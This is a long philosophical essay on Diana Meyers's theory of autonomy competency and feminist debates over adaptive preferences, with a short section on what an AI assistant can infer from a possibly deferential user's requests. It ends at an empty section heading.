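# Autonomy competency and AI assistants that cultivate reflective skills

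## The problem of desires formed under oppression

The American philosopher Diana Tietjens Meyers uses the term "autonomy competency" for the coordinated set of skills by which a person finds out what she really wants, shapes who she is and acts accordingly. She set out the idea in *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), a book about how people can run their own lives when their upbringing has shaped so much of what they want. Feminist philosophers have argued over it since. It also bears on the newer question of how an AI assistant should handle a request from someone who may never have had much chance to work out what she wants.

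Meyers's book grew out of a problem that came up in a seminar on liberal feminism. *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory* (Charles, 2006) quotes her account of it from the preface. Suppose that women say they want certain things, and that they want them because society has given them an inferior position. Anyone who gives weight to those wants gratifies what Meyers calls "warped desires" and gives in to the injustice that produced them, but disregarding them shows disrespect for the women, which also seems unjust. Meyers found no way out, and concluded that she needed to understand "why some human desires are to be taken more seriously than others".

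Suppose a young woman in a town where people think badly of mothers who work tells a careers adviser that she has no interest in a job. If he closes her file, he helps to keep that attitude in place, but signing her up for a training course anyway would mean deciding that her word about her own life counts for less than his.

Both worries are serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* lists as an open question whether satisfying women's deformed desires contributes to their oppression. But some women know well what they are accepting. Uma Narayan, whose work the Encyclopedia's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses, describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They acknowledge that the practice severely limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on men, but they also name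 its benefits, including a higher standing than other Muslim women have. Narayan objects to calling such women "compliant dupes of patriarchy", and an outsider who dismissed their reasons could hardly claim to respect them.

### Self-government

Personal autonomy is self-government by an individual. Meyers (2013) notes in *Personale Autonomie ohne Transzendenz* that, in ordinary talk, an autonomous person lives by her own standards and does not go along with the crowd. Her theory relies heavily on a distinction between merely doing what one wants and doing what one *really* wants, as autonomous people do. They are not helplessly driven by their inclinations, and they do not follow social norms automatically.

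The word "autonomy" comes from politics. When the people of a region claim autonomy, they deny that outsiders have legitimate authority over them, and an individual who claims autonomy over part of her life makes a similar denial. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out a difference between the two cases. If an army dictates to a president which laws he must approve, an observer can tell the two apart and see who is coercing whom, whereas within one person the governor and the governed are the same. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten self-government, but they disagree about what makes a brainwashed person's motives foreign to her. Oppressive socialization, the upbringing and social pressure that prepare members of a group for a subordinate position, is an even harder case because it works through parents, schools and neighbours,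 much as any other upbringing does.

Personal autonomy differs from moral and political autonomy. Moral autonomy, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant, is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that personal autonomy can concern any aspect of a life, such as a career or a marriage, whether or not a moral obligation is at stake. A person can govern herself well and still behave badly. Political autonomy concerns the rights of individuals against the state and one another. Charles observes that its theorists argue for protecting people's right to express their preferences, and assume that people already have preferences of their own. Meyers's puzzle is about whether that assumption is true.

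Freedom usually refers to a person's ability to act on her desires without obstruction, while autonomy concerns the desires themselves. A woman might have every legal freedom and use it to carry out plans that other people made for her.

Being regarded as autonomous protects a person from paternalism, which is interference in her life for her own good. Young children are not regarded as autonomous, so adults make their decisions for them. Calling a grown woman's preferences non-autonomous puts her closer to the position of a child, which is why the charge of disrespect in Meyers's puzzle has force.

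### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers and economists call a preference adaptive when a lack of better options has shaped it, often under oppression. The political theorist Jon Elster took his model from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he does not want them. For Elster, this change happens unconsciously, because wanting what one cannot have is unpleasant and losing the desire brings relief. This differs from trying grapes and learning that one dislikes them.

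Martha Nussbaum uses the term more broadly, for preferences that come from lifelong habituation. Her best-known example is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for a time with a husband who beat her. In Nussbaum's account, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also "part of women's lot in life". She had stopped thinking her situation could be different, though nothing in this account suggests that she had talked herself into liking it, as the fox did.

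Ruling out every desire with a social cause would exclude far too much, including a girl's desire to be an engineer because her aunt was one. Copp argues in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that people might have had no values at all without a culture, family and friends to shape them, so living in a society seems to be a precondition of governing oneself. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, an autonomous person need not be the ultimate source of her desires, provided that she can assess them critically. But the same article counts social conditioning among the things that can interfere with critical assessment. An account of autonomy therefore has to explain which social influences damage autonomy, and how.

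### The Deferential Wife

Philosophers most often test such accounts on an invented case. Thomas Hill introduced it in a 1973 essay in the philosophy journal The Monist, in an issue on women's liberation.

Hill's Deferential Wife devotes herself to serving her husband, which fits her idea of a woman's proper role. She dresses to suit his taste, lets him choose which guests they have to the house, and has sex when he feels like it. When a more attractive job comes up for him in another city, she moves willingly and counts her friendships and her views about where to live as insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form interests, values and ideals of her own, and when she does, she treats them as less important than his. Her deference is not part of the kind of arrangement many couples have, in which one partner gives way over money and the other over holidays.

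In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill asks whether servility could be a vice as bad as arrogance. The difficulty he sees is that there seems to be something morally defective about the submissive housewife, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, "it seems that we should have no right to complain". Theorists of autonomy later used his character to ask a different question, whether she governs herself.

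Most readers first respond that Hill's Deferential Wife lacks autonomy, since her husband's wishes appear to settle everything she does. The example is awkward because so little else is wrong. Hill describes no threats or violence from the husband. The wife is not confused about the facts of her life, and she does not struggle against her role. Unlike Vasanti, who thought that her treatment was bad, she has no complaint for a sympathetic outsider to take up.

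### Frankfurt's test, and how she passes it

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised the most influential test for whether a desire is a person's own. It starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to be free of that craving is a second-order desire. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a person's desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves her to act. In a 1971 paper, quoted in Pomona College teaching material, he wrote that a person exercises freedom of the will "in securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions".

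Frankfurt illustrated the idea with drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. He takes the drug anyway, acting on a desire he disowns. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the craving but no second-order volition for or against it. The willing addict is glad of his craving. If it began to fade, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back. In later work Frankfurt required that a person identify with her desire wholeheartedly. Many philosophers read the result as an account of autonomy, in which a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it.

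Hill's character appears, from the description, to pass this test. She wants to do as her husband wishes, and she wants that desire to guide her conduct because she thinks a wife should live this way. She has no contrary volition. Andrea Westlund, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, finds her remarkable partly because she "seems so unambivalent about her subservient role". A wife who served her husband in the same way but resented it would do worse on the test, although she has kept more independence of mind. More complete training in deference leaves a woman with fewer doubts, so she does better on the test.

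According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strictest accounts of this type treat both the origin and the content of a person's higher-order attitudes as irrelevant to whether she is autonomous. She doesn't need to have done anything to acquire them. On these accounts, any addict who doesn't object to her addiction governs herself, as does any wife who doesn't object to her subordination.

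Asking the Deferential Wife to reflect on whether she endorses her endorsement may not help, because oppression may have tainted her reflective judgments as much as her everyday decisions, an objection that Meyers and several others have pressed. If her second-order judgment needs a third-order judgment to certify it, the third-order judgment needs certifying too, and so on without end. Philosophers such as John Christman and Alfred Mele have therefore added conditions about how the reflection came about, for instance that no distorting factor affected it. This seems to be an improvement, but it brings back the question of which influences distort.

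Susan Babbitt argues that the concept of autonomy does not apply to the Deferential Wife's kind of self, because habitual servility defines her sense of self. Babbitt's conclusion matches most people's first response to the case, but it relies on a judgment about servility that is not part of Frankfurt's test.

### Procedure and substance

The disagreement between Frankfurt and Babbitt is part of a wider one between procedural and substantive accounts of autonomy. On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous because of how the person reached it, whatever its content. A substantive account also sets conditions on what an autonomous person may value or believe, or on how she regards herself. On strong versions, nobody can autonomously prefer to be subservient. On weaker versions, her preferences can have any content, but she must have something like self-respect or a sense of her own worth.

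*Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (2024) reports that proceduralists keep content out of their theories for practical reasons. They fear that a theory with built-in content will impose one idea of the good life, dismiss every woman who embraces a traditional role, and give people an excuse for coercion. Meyers is also a proceduralist, but for her the procedure is using learned skills rather than endorsing one's desires. Theorists still disagree about whether any procedure is enough for autonomy, and Khader (2020) notes that feminist theorists' intuitions differ even about a woman who reflectively endorses wifely submission.

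### What an assistant has to go on

An AI assistant's evidence about what its user wants is mostly her reported preference, meaning what she tells it she wants in a request, an instruction or a rating. An old friend of the Deferential Wife would have more evidence. The friend might remember what the wife cared about before the marriage, or notice that she goes quiet when her husband comes into the room.

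Suppose the Deferential Wife asks an assistant to help her write a resignation letter because her husband has had a better offer in another city. The same request could come from a woman who has thought about the move for months, and whose husband gave up a job for her the last time. Hill had to stipulate that his character's deference was not half of a bargain, and the assistant can't tell from the request whether it is. If the assistant asks whether she is sure, the Deferential Wife will sincerely answer that she is. The question in effect repeats Frankfurt's test, and she passes it again. Ratings have the same weakness, because she will give high marks to answers that help her defer, and training a model on those marks will make it better at helping her do so.

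The evidence for suspicion is no better. An assistant that inferred oppression from the letter would be wrong about the woman whose turn it was to move, and it would be telling both women, based on a few lines of text, that they did not know what they really wanted.

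## Autonomy as a set of skills

Meyers would distinguish the Deferential Wife from the woman who has thought about the move for months by how each reached her decision and how skilled she was at making it. Most of Meyers's theory describes the skills involved.

### No self beneath the upbringing

One natural way to sort a person's own desires from the rest is to suppose that she has a core self, which parents, teachers and neighbours have covered over but not altered, and that she is autonomous when she acts from it. Meyers calls such theories ontological because they make autonomy depend on the existence of an agent whom socialization has not touched. On such a theory, a person who wants to be autonomous has to get rid of everything outside this core. In a passage of the 1989 book that Charles quotes, Meyers says the aim is to "cleanse the individual of the stain of socialization".

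Meyers accepts from Freud and Marx that people can't escape social influence to find an unsocialized self. She agrees that social influence can threaten autonomy and that a person needs some control over what her upbringing has made of her. But she argues that escaping social influence wouldn't make a person autonomous even if it were possible. Someone who found her unsocialized self would be governed by whatever traits it happened to have. If she had been born timid, her real self would be timid, and any courage she learned from her friends would count as foreign to her, so people with unlucky dispositions could never govern themselves.

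Charles reports a related complaint, that people can't change a self they merely discover. She doubts, with what seems good reason, that the complaint applies to all the theories Meyers had in view, because in Frankfurt's theory a person partly makes herself who she is by identifying with some of her desires.

For Meyers, the authentic self consists of autonomy competency together with the traits, values, interests and goals that come from exercising it. A woman's love of gardening can be part of her authentic self even if she learned it from her grandmother, provided she has paid some attention to whether it suits her. In her summary of the first part of the book, Meyers promises an account that acknowledges "people's enmeshment in social relations", and her definition allows for this because it sets no condition on where a trait came from.

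Meyers describes the authentic self as an identity that a person chooses, rooted in her most lasting feelings and strongest convictions, which she then examines. A beginner already has feelings and convictions, though she examines them clumsily at first. What she learns from acting on them gives her more to go on the next time. So the definition isn't circular, even though a person is supposed to consult her authentic self about what to do and has one only as a result of such consultations.

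### The activities and the skills

Meyers divides autonomy into self-discovery (finding out what one feels, wants and cares about), self-definition (deciding what kind of person to be) and self-direction (acting accordingly).

These activities affect one another, and Charles reads the theory as describing an equilibrium among them. She imagines John, who goes to work in a daycare centre, where he needs patience and a sense of what children want. Either the work makes him more nurturing or he has to find another career. Charles also retells Meyers's example of James, who overloads his schedule and so strengthens a tendency to be superficial. He has to notice the tendency and decide whether he minds it. If he does, he might take on fewer projects and explore them more deeply.

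According to Meyers, people who have autonomy skills are responsible for how they turn out. Such a person has her own standards, is unlikely to overlook a serious failure to meet them, and is inventive enough to find ways to correct it. If she leaves a trait alone, we can reasonably assume that she accepts it, at least for now. But she may try and fail to get rid of a trait she dislikes, and that doesn't make it part of her authentic self. For example, a man who has fought his temper for twenty years is not authentically bad-tempered just because he still sometimes loses it.

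The skills fall into four groups, which Burrow, in *Bodily Limits to Autonomy*, takes from Meyers's writings: introspection, imagination, reasoning and volition.

Introspection is the ability to notice one's feelings and desires and to interpret them correctly. A nurse who feels a knot in her stomach every Sunday evening might conclude that she is tired of nursing. When she pays closer attention, she realizes that the feeling began when a new manager took over the ward, and that she still likes the patients.

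Imagination lets a person see options she overlooks out of habit. A man who has spent every Christmas at his parents' house pictures staying at home for once, including the phone call he would have to make and what he would do with the afternoon. He may still go to his parents', but it will no longer be only because he hasn't thought of doing anything else.

People use reasoning to compare their options. For example, a couple who want to move to the country to have a garden might add up the hours they would spend commuting and find that they would get home after dark for half the year.

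Volition is the ability to hold to a decision and carry it out despite pressure from other people. Someone who has decided to stop working at weekends needs it when her manager rings on Friday afternoon to say that everyone else has agreed to come in.

Self-discovery depends most on introspection, self-direction depends most on volition, and self-definition takes a lot of imagination and reasoning. But the skills have to work together. The nurse's insight will do her little good if she can't imagine asking for a transfer or can't bring herself to ask.

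Meyers has avoided giving a definitive list, and her later books add to this one. Charles reproduces eight kinds of skill from *Gender in the Mirror* (2002). Besides the original four, they include communication skills, for learning from what other people have noticed and know, and memory skills, for recalling relevant experiences, whether one's own, a friend's or a character's in a novel. Self-nurturing skills keep a person steady through mistakes and let her correct her picture of herself without losing self-respect. Interpersonal skills let her join with others to change the institutions and cultural norms that obstruct her plans.

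The additions make autonomy less solitary. If a friend remarks that the nurse always comes back cheerful from choir practice, the nurse may learn something that introspection would not have shown her. The interpersonal skills also help with obstacles that a person cannot overcome through introspection or resolve alone. A woman may know that she wants to be a surgeon and have the resolve to become one, but still be unable to do so until she and others have persuaded the medical school to admit women.

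In *Being Yourself* (2004), a collection of her essays, Meyers also gives the body a role in autonomy. Burrow observes that earlier versions of the theory favour psychological skills, and that Meyers came to think people carry meanings in their bodies, some of them harmful, which they can change by using their bodies in new ways, such as in dance or self-defence. Burrow thinks Meyers says too little about how this would work, and supplies an explanation for self-defence. A student can tell for herself whether she has escaped a tight grip on her wrist, and after doing it many times she has a confidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reassurance. Burrow argues that this confidence strengthens the readiness to resist other people's unwarranted demands and the resolve to carry out one's own plans, both of which Meyers had listed among the requirements of autonomy. Burrow's argument is philosophical,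 and Burrow doesn't measure whether women who take such classes go on to resist pressure elsewhere.

### Martin and Sharon

Meyers introduces the theory through two invented people. Martin is a doctor's son whose parents have always prepared him to follow his father into medicine and have taught him to feel deeply guilty when he falls short of their expectations. At college he takes premedical courses, does very well in the sciences, and meets his other requirements with the easiest classes he can find. His results get him into the medical school his father attended. The training wears him down, and he often feels that he is running one pointless gauntlet after another, but it never occurs to him to examine these feelings, let alone reconsider his career. At forty he is a respected and prosperous surgeon.

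Sharon is the only daughter of a widowed high school tennis coach. He dotes on her and hopes to pass on his love of sport, but he knows how much pressure a parent can exert and he holds back. She plays well enough to win a sports scholarship. She arrives at college without a career in mind and takes her studies seriously despite the training and tournaments. Each semester she asks herself which courses appeal to her, and whether to try one that doesn't yet or that might prove too hard. Over time the rivalry among her teammates starts to trouble her, and she comes to disapprove of her coaches' focus on winning. She weighs the money she could make from tennis against her other interests, asks the financial aid office how else she might pay for her education, and leaves the team. She decides to become a physiotherapist and specialize in sports medicine. When her coaches try to lure her back,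 she turns them down without giving it further thought.

Meyers finds the difference between Sharon and Martin in how they made their choices. Sharon noticed that she was unhappy, looked for alternatives, compared them and acted. Martin did none of this, and Meyers thinks he very probably couldn't have. Although he may be doing what he wants, nothing in his story suggests that it is what he *really* wants. Parental influence as such can't be what separates the two, because both had fathers with hopes for them and both ended up close to their father's world. The content of their choices can't be either, since surgery is as good a career as physiotherapy.

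She doesn't claim that Martin would have given up medicine if he had thought about it. A more skilled Martin might have asked himself what the gruelling training was for, talked to some lawyers and engineers, and still become the same surgeon. On a procedural account, this second Martin is autonomous and the first isn't, although they have the same job, house and father.

The contrast between Sharon and Martin is a little too convenient. Sharon changes course, and it is easy to mistake admiration for that change for admiration of her autonomy. By Meyers's standard, she would be just as autonomous if she had asked the same questions and stayed with tennis, but she would be a much less vivid example, and a stranger who knew only her career would have trouble telling her from Martin. Meyers also has to stipulate that Sharon judged herself realistically and that nobody put improper pressure on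 her.

### Life plans and acting without thinking

People direct their lives on two scales, which Meyers calls episodic and programmatic. A person directs herself episodically when she asks what she can do and what she really wants to do in a particular situation, and then does it. Programmatic self-direction concerns how she wants to live, including which talents to develop, what relationships to have, and which goals to pursue. In Charles's example, Jill might decide not to eat meat at dinner tonight, or to become a vegetarian.

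Sharon's choice of courses each semester is episodic and prepares her to choose a career well. Martin also chooses courses each semester, but he follows a plan he has never examined. He avoids the humanities and social sciences as far as he can, so he misses the classes most likely to make him reconsider that plan.

Autonomy on one scale doesn't guarantee it on the other. Martin may make autonomous medical decisions or take his own stand within his profession. Meyers also describes a clinically insane artist who has little control over most of his life, though his art is his own. She considers whether a long enough series of good episodic decisions would amount to directing one's life programmatically. She concludes that it would not, because people can be satisfied with each step and still reject the whole once they see it. Someone might gladly accept one promotion after another and discover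 at fifty that she has given her working life to a company she despises.

A person's life plan consists of her answers to the question of how she wants to live, along with some idea of how to bring that life about. Meyers describes it as a partial and largely schematic idea of a life worth living, fitted to one individual. It has to include at least one activity she consciously wants to pursue, value she wants to promote, or emotional tie she wants to keep up. Some parts may be detailed and others little more than a direction. She can fill in a part when its time comes or drop a goal that no longer stands up to scrutiny, and the plan has to leave room for desires she didn't foresee.

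Meyers introduces this looseness partly to answer the objection that only a self-conscious, articulate elite could be autonomous in her sense. She thinks almost every healthy person has a life plan, except possibly people who constantly lack basic necessities.

Someone without a plan would find it hard to be autonomous. Socialization runs so deep that a person can't assume her first impulse shows what she really wants. Without a plan, she would have to question herself afresh over every personal decision, which would leave little time to act, and it is unclear what she would consult, since she would have no settled commitments. Meyers compares two pregnant teenagers. One wants to be an Olympic sprinter and believes that abortion is morally permissible, which gives her a clear reason to have one early. The other has no firm goals or moral views and has to rely on the feelings and arguments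 of the moment, which her upbringing and fright are likely to influence. The comparison shows how a plan helps in a crisis, but it is weaker evidence that everyone needs one, because a girl with no fixed goals might still have friends to talk to, a good sense of her own moods and a few weeks to think.

Nobody can deliberate consciously before every action, so a theory that required it would make autonomous living impossible. According to Meyers, Sharon's quick refusals to her coaches can still be autonomous if they fit her life plan, she chose that plan autonomously, and she still holds it autonomously. The last condition requires her to be the sort of person who would notice changes in herself, for example if physiotherapy began to bore her.

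Martin doesn't stop to deliberate either, and his actions fit his plan at least as well as Sharon's refusals fit hers. But he adopted the plan out of regard for his parents and ignores the signs that it doesn't suit him, so the fit doesn't make his actions autonomous. An observer who watched each of them make a snap decision would see no difference. They differ in what they did years earlier and in what they would do now if something began to feel wrong.

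### Why Meyers calls it a competency

According to Charles, Meyers's 1989 book compares autonomy to practical abilities such as carpentry and cooking. A competent cook needs several separate skills, such as chopping, seasoning and timing, and has to be able to use them together. Someone who can recite recipes but always burns the onions isn't a competent cook, and neither is someone who once made a perfect omelette by luck.

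Meyers thinks that nearly everyone is born with the potential for autonomy but learns the skills of consulting oneself from other people, and that some institutions encourage people to use those skills while others undermine them. This helps explain how socialization can be both a source of autonomy and a threat to it. Sharon and Martin were both thoroughly socialized, but only Sharon became able to ask herself what she wanted. Her father brought her up to try things and to take her own reactions seriously, while Martin's parents taught him to feel guilty when he fell short of their expectations.

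Competence also comes in degrees. Most people cook somewhere between badly and very well, and most people are likewise partly autonomous. Under Frankfurt's test, each desire either passes or fails. If autonomy comes in degrees, an observer can say that a woman's skills are weak in some respects without saying that she has no mind of her own, which makes the judgment that troubled Meyers less insulting.

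A competency also has a function, which provides a standard for judging how well someone exercises it. The function of carpentry is to make wooden objects and buildings, and that of cooking is to make tasty and nourishing meals. A cook can depart from every recipe and still be a good one if the food is good. Autonomous people can likewise go about things in very different ways, one by writing lists and another by talking with her sister. They can also misjudge what they want, just as good cooks sometimes spoil a dish. Meyers requires only that they be able to correct their mistakes.

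The comparison works less well for judging results. Anyone who tastes the soup can judge it, but Charles notes that, according to Meyers, only the individual can ultimately measure her own autonomy. To do so she needs the same skills she is trying to measure, and a person who lacks them may not notice. Martin at forty, for example, would probably say that his life was going well.

### The integrated personality

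Meyers says that the function of autonomy competency is self-government. She admits that this isn't much help, since self-government was what needed explaining. She looks for a more definite aim that would support it, and proposes an integrated personality.

Meyers values integration partly because it helps explain how quick refusals like Sharon's can be autonomous. A person whose traits and goals conflict will often be paralysed by doubt, and when she does act spontaneously, she can have little confidence that the action reflects who she is. Unreflective action can be autonomous only if it comes from an integrated personality. Integration also appeals to Meyers because it concerns how a personality is organized and leaves open which traits it contains, so a gentle person and a fierce one can both be integrated.

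She tests the idea on Stanley, a social worker. In similar circumstances, he sometimes throws himself into his work with great zeal and is sometimes excessively modest and careless about it. These swings come from changes of mood, not from differences in his energy or surroundings. Stanley is neurotic but sane. He sees the swings clearly and regards them as an acceptable side of a many-sided personality.

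Meyers argues that Stanley isn't fully autonomous, although he knows what he is like, says he accepts it and acts accordingly. He would probably pass Frankfurt's test too. Meyers thinks that what he calls acceptance can only be toleration, or even indifference. Suppose his zeal goes with a wish to excel in his profession and his modesty with a wish to get on with his colleagues. His colleagues dislike ambition, and people who hang back don't rise to the top. Meyers concludes that he lacks full autonomy whether or not both wishes can be satisfied. If they can't, he is bound to frustrate one of them. If they can, he hasn't found out how, and his swings between zeal and modesty satisfy neither.

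She qualifies this in two ways. Stanley may have good reason to put up with his moods for a time, perhaps because they release anxiety that would otherwise build up, as long as he tries to find out what is causing them. People can also have lasting desires that they can't fully satisfy together, and she says a conception of autonomy that required them to stamp one out would be a poor one. She objects to conflicts that a person can't settle by giving each desire its own sphere or its own turn, or by satisfying both to an acceptable degree.

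Stanley might have chosen to be changeable, perhaps because he enjoys keeping people guessing or refuses to become staid in middle age. Meyers thinks such people are rare and that most erratic people don't know what they want, but she allows the possibility. This Stanley really wants to be unpredictable, but he may not really want to do any of the particular things he does. Any action is compatible with being unpredictable, so his plan gives him no reason to prefer one to another. Although he controls the general character of his life, he has little control over what he does from day to day.

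The lawyer Jennifer has the opposite problem. Her colleagues know her as aggressive, demanding and merciless, while her family knows her as an attentive and gentle mother. She is unaware of the difference. At work she can't clearly picture her home life, and at home she loses sight of her work, so she can never weigh one against the other. Meyers argues that people like Jennifer have no higher vantage point from which to direct these changes of role. She also thinks such splits usually arise because people adapt to others' demands, and seldom because they planned them.

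An integrated person can behave differently in different settings, mourning at a funeral in the morning and celebrating at a wedding in the afternoon. Meyers describes a personality as made up of "characterological strands", which include virtues, faults, principles, attachments and ways of handling experience. In an integrated personality these strands mostly don't conflict, and they can combine in many ways as the situation requires. Julia, for example, is even-tempered, so she can spend time with people whose opinions she rejects without changing her own. When she gets angry, she usually feels that the offence was too serious for a mild response, and she doesn't regard the anger as an intrusion. This matters because Meyers requires an integrated person to be broadly content with her traits and how they show in her actions.

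Meyers doesn't require an autonomous person to be content with her circumstances. In one example, two painters exhibit in Paris at the start of the twentieth century, and critics jeer at them as wild beasts. Henri is delighted. Maxine is humiliated, but she can't adopt a more popular style without giving up her integrity as an artist. Both are autonomous, even though Maxine is unhappy. Meyers also rejects the idea that an autonomous person has to be eccentric, because if autonomy required defying convention, it would still depend on what was conventional.

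### Objections from divided lives

Critics have doubted that integration is as neutral as Meyers supposes. Margaret Urban Walker, a moral philosopher whose work Charles applies to Meyers, argues that modern philosophers tend to picture a good life as a well-run career. They expect a person to organize her whole life under a plan, supervise herself in carrying it out, and be able to account for it afterwards. Walker finds this picture in John Rawls, Bernard Williams and Charles Taylor, who disagree about much else. She traces it to the circumstances of middle-class men in modern industrial societies, and says it would have made no sense to very many people a few centuries ago.

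Charles concedes that Meyers avoids much of this. On Meyers's account, a life plan can be built around friends or children, and several of the skills depend on other people. But Charles thinks the central picture remains, because Meyers still asks people to give their lives an overall direction and act in line with it. Charles also argues that self-government always means having power over oneself, so the idea brings a mentality of domination into how a person treats herself. She argues that no revision could remove this without abandoning autonomy.

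Meyers has a fair answer to the objection about careers. The loose, half-articulated plans she describes are very different from a career, and a village midwife three centuries ago could have had such a plan. The charge of domination is less persuasive. James doesn't dominate himself when he takes on fewer projects, and Sharon's story is mostly about listening to her own discontent. Martin, who kept going whatever he felt, is much closer to what Charles has in mind, and Meyers uses him as her example of someone who lacks autonomy.

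The objection from divided identities is harder to meet. Charles draws it from María Lugones, a feminist philosopher who wrote about people living between cultures. Lugones pointed out that when mayonnaise curdles, it separates into oily yolk and yolky oil, neither of which is pure. She thought a person can be many in the same way, without being either a unified self or a collection of clean fragments. According to Charles, Meyers assumes too much unity within the self and separates the self too sharply from its surroundings.

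A student whose parents emigrated before she was born might let her elders speak first at home and not contradict them, but argue with her professors at university. Meyers wouldn't call her fragmented for this alone. The student knows that she does both, can compare them, and may value deference and argument each in its place, so her case is closer to Julia's than to Jennifer's.

But suppose her family thinks it disgraceful for a daughter to argue, her professors find deferential students dull, and she wants the respect of both. She can't keep the two desires apart, because her cousins attend the same university, and she can't satisfy both to an acceptable degree, because neither side will accept half-measures. By the standard Meyers applied to Stanley, this student can't be fully autonomous, however well she understands herself. Yet Stanley's difficulty came at least partly from his own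 moods, while hers comes from the people around her. It seems wrong to say that she governs herself less well than a student whose family and professors happen to agree.

Meyers's treatment of Maxine suggests a better answer. Maxine also has conflicting desires, since she wants the public to admire her and wants to paint as she does, but Meyers still counts her as autonomous. Unlike Jennifer, Maxine can consider both desires together and decide which matters more to her. If this ability is what autonomy requires, the student can be autonomous too, even if she never reconciles her family with her professors, and even if she decides to go on disappointing each of them in turn. A person's desires would then not need to fit together, but she would still need to be able to compare them.

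Meyers took up the subject herself in her 2000 essay *Intersectional Identity and the Authentic Self?: Opposites Attract!* An intersectional identity comes from belonging to several social groups at once, for instance as a woman who is also black and working-class. Meyers argues that such a person can reach an authentic self by using her autonomy skills to understand how these memberships have shaped her and what she wants to do about it. This answers the suspicion that only people with simple identities can be authentic. It doesn't settle how much harmony people with intersectional identities have to achieve, and when Meyers revised her chapter for the 2013 German translation, she kept the claim that an autonomous life requires an integrated personality.

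Zillmer (2008), in *The Unity of Identity*, argues that the elements of a person's identity, including her desires, projects, principles and group memberships, are ideally unified. One can accept this ideal and still deny that a person must be unified to govern herself. On this more modest view, Jennifer would become more autonomous once she could think about her children at her desk and about her clients at home, and decide how much of herself to give to each, even if her work and her family still competed.

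## How oppression stunts the skills

Martin, the surgeon who never examined his choice of career, is a doctor's son and a prosperous man. Nobody would call him oppressed, so a person can evidently lack autonomy skills without belonging to an oppressed group. But Meyers thinks oppression does the same kind of damage to whole groups at once, and her main example is how girls grow up.

Children learn autonomy skills from other people, so the adults around them can train these skills, neglect them or punish their use. Suppose a father asks his daughter whether she wants to keep up the piano, and acts on her answer. She gets practice in consulting her feelings and learns that her answer counts. Another girl's parents pay for the lessons each term without asking her. They don't forbid her to have an opinion, but she gets no practice in forming one. A third girl says she hates the piano, and her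 mother sends her to her room for ingratitude. She learns to keep such feelings to herself, and after some years she may no longer notice them.

One family's habits need not matter much if the child can learn the skills elsewhere, but under oppression she often can't, because her school, church and first employer repeat what she learned at home. Burrow adds that some of the lessons are physical. Girls learn to keep their elbows in and their knees together, and to see their bodies as something for others to look at. Violence is a harsher lesson. A woman who finds that nothing she does stops a man from hitting her may stop trying and do nothing as a defence.

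A lack of practice also tends to get worse with time. Keller (1997) explains in *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics* that self-respect and autonomy support each other in Meyers's theory. People judge an action partly by whether they could take it and keep their self-respect, and they gain self-respect from knowing that they have chosen for themselves. A girl who rarely makes choices therefore has little self-respect to guide her when she has to make one.

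### What girls and boys learn

Meyers discussed women's upbringing in a 1987 article in The Journal of Philosophy, *Personal Autonomy and the Paradox of Feminine Socialization*, and at greater length in her 1989 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* describes a dilemma for feminists who write on the subject. They believe that subordination seriously harms women. If it leaves women unable to govern themselves, feminists seem to be agreeing with the old view that women aren't full agents. But it is harder to say what the harm is if women govern themselves perfectly well despite it.

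Simone de Beauvoir, the French philosopher who wrote *The Second Sex*, called women "mutilated". She thought they grow up treating themselves as objects and depending on other people's approval, and are content to give up responsibility for their own freedom. According to Charles, Meyers agrees that girls' upbringing encourages narcissism and altruism, and that both threaten autonomy. A girl who keeps asking how she looks to others, or what others need, has less attention left for what she wants. But Meyers denies that this makes autonomy impossible for women.

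Meyers relied on psychological research available in the 1980s, which described women as less confident of their abilities than men, more sensitive to other people's opinions and easier to influence. It also described them as more likely to put off decisions about their careers and lives until they knew whom they would marry and what he would expect. Of Meyers's skills, volition suffers most, because a person who doubts herself finds it hard to hold to a decision when others object. Imagination also suffers if a girl hears about only one kind of life, as a wife and mother at home.

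The same upbringing develops other abilities. Meyers grants that women on the whole know themselves better than men do. Caring for a child also takes skills, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists sensitivity to the child's point of view and a readiness to adapt among them. These abilities don't automatically help a mother govern her own life, though. She may be very good at working out why a two-year-old is crying but hardly ever ask why she herself is unhappy.

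Boys' upbringing also has gaps. Meyers cites studies and anecdotes about men who find it hard to discuss their feelings, which makes them less able to consult themselves and more distrustful of close relationships. A man who has told everyone for ten years that his job is fine may no longer know whether it is. For this reason, Meyers doesn't recommend raising girls the way boys are raised. She still thinks boys' upbringing is better for autonomy overall, because boys learn to expect a wider choice of lives, get more practice making decisions, and become more assertive and independent-minded.

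This ranking is open to doubt, even on Meyers's own theory. She holds that the skills have to work together, and a man like Martin, with a strong will and little self-knowledge, may spend forty years pursuing something he doesn't want. It isn't obvious that he governs himself better than a woman who knows what she wants but gives way too easily. The studies are also decades old and compare averages. Charles remarks that the girl Meyers describes seems to have a privileged background, with a mother who stays at home and is raising her to do the same. A girl who expected to start factory work at sixteen would have learned different things. The account of how skills fail to develop is more convincing than the claims about which sex has more of them.

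### Minimal, medial and full autonomy

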